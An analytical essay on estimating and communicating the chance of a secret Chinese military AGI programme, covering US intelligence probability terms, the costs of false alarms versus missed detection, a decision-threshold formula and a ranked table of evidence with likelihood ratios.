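
American intelligence agencies now share a standard that defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent and "almost no chance" as 1 to 5 percent. Under that standard, an estimate of 7.2 percent would be "very unlikely" and one of 1.1 percent would be "almost no chance".

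The agencies rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. So an analyst can think a programme very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement, because one good source could change it. Under the standard, analysts should not state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

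"There is no evidence of a programme" is the most misleading phrase, because an analyst could write it after a thorough search or none at all. A more useful statement would include the size of programme, the sources and the date. For example, an analyst could write that satellite images and chip records up to November 2026 make a large programme at a dedicated site very unlikely, but could not reveal a small one.

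### The costs of each error

A false alarm about a Chinese AGI programme could help to create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if people come to believe that a race is under way. A race would leave less time for research on keeping AI under control and make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on that research.

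The discussion already includes the use of military force. In August 2026 Stokes's report for CNAS recommended that officials rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI effort, to learn when and how Washington might act. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) says the options in the report range from cyberattacks and physical sabotage to strikes on Chinese data centres. At an event on 3 September, Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future uses extremely reckless and warned of war between two nuclear powers. A commentary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, which reported both men's remarks, said that airing the proposal in public was enough to poison the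 atmosphere.

Stokes's question about intelligence is sensible, but satellite images of a data centre couldn't supply the justification, because they don't identify its users. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that either country would go to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity, but suggests the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

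Failing to detect a military AGI program could also be very damaging. An earlier CNAS study warned of "strategic surprise" if China made military AI breakthroughs in secret, according to the South China Morning Post. The United States might not learn of a system that could find its submarines or break into its networks until China used it. The extent of the damage is uncertain. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into useful weapons or economic growth at a reasonable cost.

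Different responses therefore need different levels of proof. Let *p* be the chance of a programme, *F* the cost of acting if there is none, and *M* the harm that acting would prevent if there is one. Acting is worthwhile when *p × M* is greater than *(1 − p) × F*, which means when:

*p > F ÷ (F + M)*

Better tracking of chips does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the harm it would prevent when a programme exists (*M*) is 99 times the harm it would do when none exists (*F*), tracking is justified once the chance of a programme exceeds 1 percent. For a strike on a data centre, *F* could include the harm of a war. Even if *M* were just as large, the chance of a programme would have to exceed 50 percent to justify the strike. If the strike would prevent only a fifth of that harm, because the model had already been copied elsewhere, the chance would have to exceed 83 percent.

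### What would move the estimate

CNAS also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of leading models. Such tracking is more useful if analysts decide beforehand how much weight to give each finding. The list below ranks eight possible findings by how far each would move an estimate that starts at 10 percent.

| Rank | Finding | Illustrative likelihood ratio | 10 percent would become |
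|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authenticated order that funds human-level AI for the PLA | 1,000 | 99% |
| 2 | Matching accounts from two insiders with no contact with each other | 100 | 92% |
| 3 | Authenticated guidance in which China's leaders consider a military AGI programme and reject it | 1/20 | 0.6% |
| 4 | A military site with frontier-scale cooling and power, no ordinary explanation and a staff of model-training specialists | 20 | 69% |
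| 5 | A dozen such specialists who stop publishing and join the same defence institute | 10 | 53% |
| 6 | PLA tenders that refer to a powerful general model trained by the military | 4 | 31% |
| 7 | One anonymous insider whose account nobody can check | 3 | 25% |
| 8 | A ban on publishing the weights of China's best models | 1.3 | 13% |

The third and fourth findings are equally strong evidence, but in opposite directions. An account from one insider ranks far below accounts from two because a second witness makes invention or error much less likely, unless both heard the same rumour. A tender for a military model ranks below the movement of specialists because the PLA could train a general model for translation and planning without aiming at AGI.

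A full account of who owns China's AI chips would rank near the top of a list of evidence for detecting large programmes, since 146,000 missing chips would be hard to explain. It would rank near the bottom of a separate list for small programmes, because 2,000 missing chips could fall within the count's margin of error.

Beijing's October proposal to limit model exports is a step towards the last finding. An analyst who chose a ratio of 1.3 in September would raise a 10 percent estimate to less than 13 percent, even if the proposal became a complete ban.
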